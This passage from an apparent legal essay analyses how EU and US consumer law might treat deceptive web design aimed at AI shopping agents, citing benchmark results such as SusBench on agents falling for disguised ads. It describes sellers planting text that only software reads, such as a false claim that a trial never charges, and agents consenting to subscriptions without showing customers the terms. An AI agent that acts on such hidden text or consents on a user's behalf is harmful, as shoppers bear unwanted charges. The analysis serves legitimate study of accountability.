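An agent that reads a page's code can read a price in small grey text as easily as the headline, though a person might miss it. If most customers shopped through agents, the seller could argue that the price was available to them. This argument would be stronger under the EU's typical-consumer test than under the FTC's significant-minority test. The seller would still need evidence that agents act on what they read, and in SusBench agents investigated hidden information even less often than people did.

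A design can also fool only machines, sometimes by accident. On a coffee shop's website in SusBench, the agent software Browser Use drew a box around a fake checkout button for the model but left the small word "Advertisement" outside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 fell for disguised advertisements more than half the time in Browser Use, while the two agents that saw only the screenshot fell for them 16% of the time. A seller who clearly labels an advertisement for people has done little wrong if an agent's software loses the label.

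A seller could also mislead an agent on purpose, for example by stating on the supplement page, in text that only software reads, that the trial never leads to a charge. Read literally, the deception rules might not cover this, because the FTC's test and the UCPD protect consumers, Article 10(1) of the proposed Digital Fairness Act (DFA) also refers to consumers, and no person reading the page would see the lie.

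On a broader reading, the seller has used the agent to mislead the shopper into believing that the trial is free, much as someone can deceive an employer by lying to an assistant. This reading fits the purpose of these laws better, since the literal one would let sellers lie to anyone's agent. The seller's intent would also be easy to infer, because the text is meant only for agents.

The EU test for practices aimed at a particular group is one route to the broader reading, since people who shop through agents could be such a group. An authority could then run common agents on the page and record what they buy. Simulating human shoppers is only a substitute for surveying them, but the agents' behavior would be direct evidence. The result could depend on which agents the authority chose, since susceptibility in the Purdue tests ranged from 12% to 72%.

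In the United States, the unfairness test may fit better, because it doesn't require that anyone be misled. An unwanted charge is an injury, and lying to software has no obvious benefit. The seller would argue that customers could have avoided the charge by supervising their agents. Tang and colleagues' results weaken that defense, since two-thirds of the people who watched Operator still missed the hidden information.

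ROSCA requires the customer's express informed consent for subscriptions. An agent that ticks a box may have consented for the customer, who may know nothing about the terms. If the agent instead shows the customer the $59.95 monthly charge and waits for an answer, there is much clearer evidence of consent.

Guo and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the website's designer or the agent's developer is to blame when a deceptive offer misleads an agent, and suggest that future rules may need to set standards for both. Tang and colleagues want legal protections to cover people who act through agents, and rules to close what they call an accountability gap.

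The seller and the agent's developer can both be at fault. A seller who lies about a trial has broken consumer law even if a better agent would have caught the lie. The developer's liability depends partly on what it promised. In the United States, a company that advertises its agent as protection against deceptive offers is making an objective claim and needs a reasonable basis for it. A test like those described here could provide that basis, but only if it used the version on sale and separately counted the runs in which the agent avoided the trick because it never reached it.
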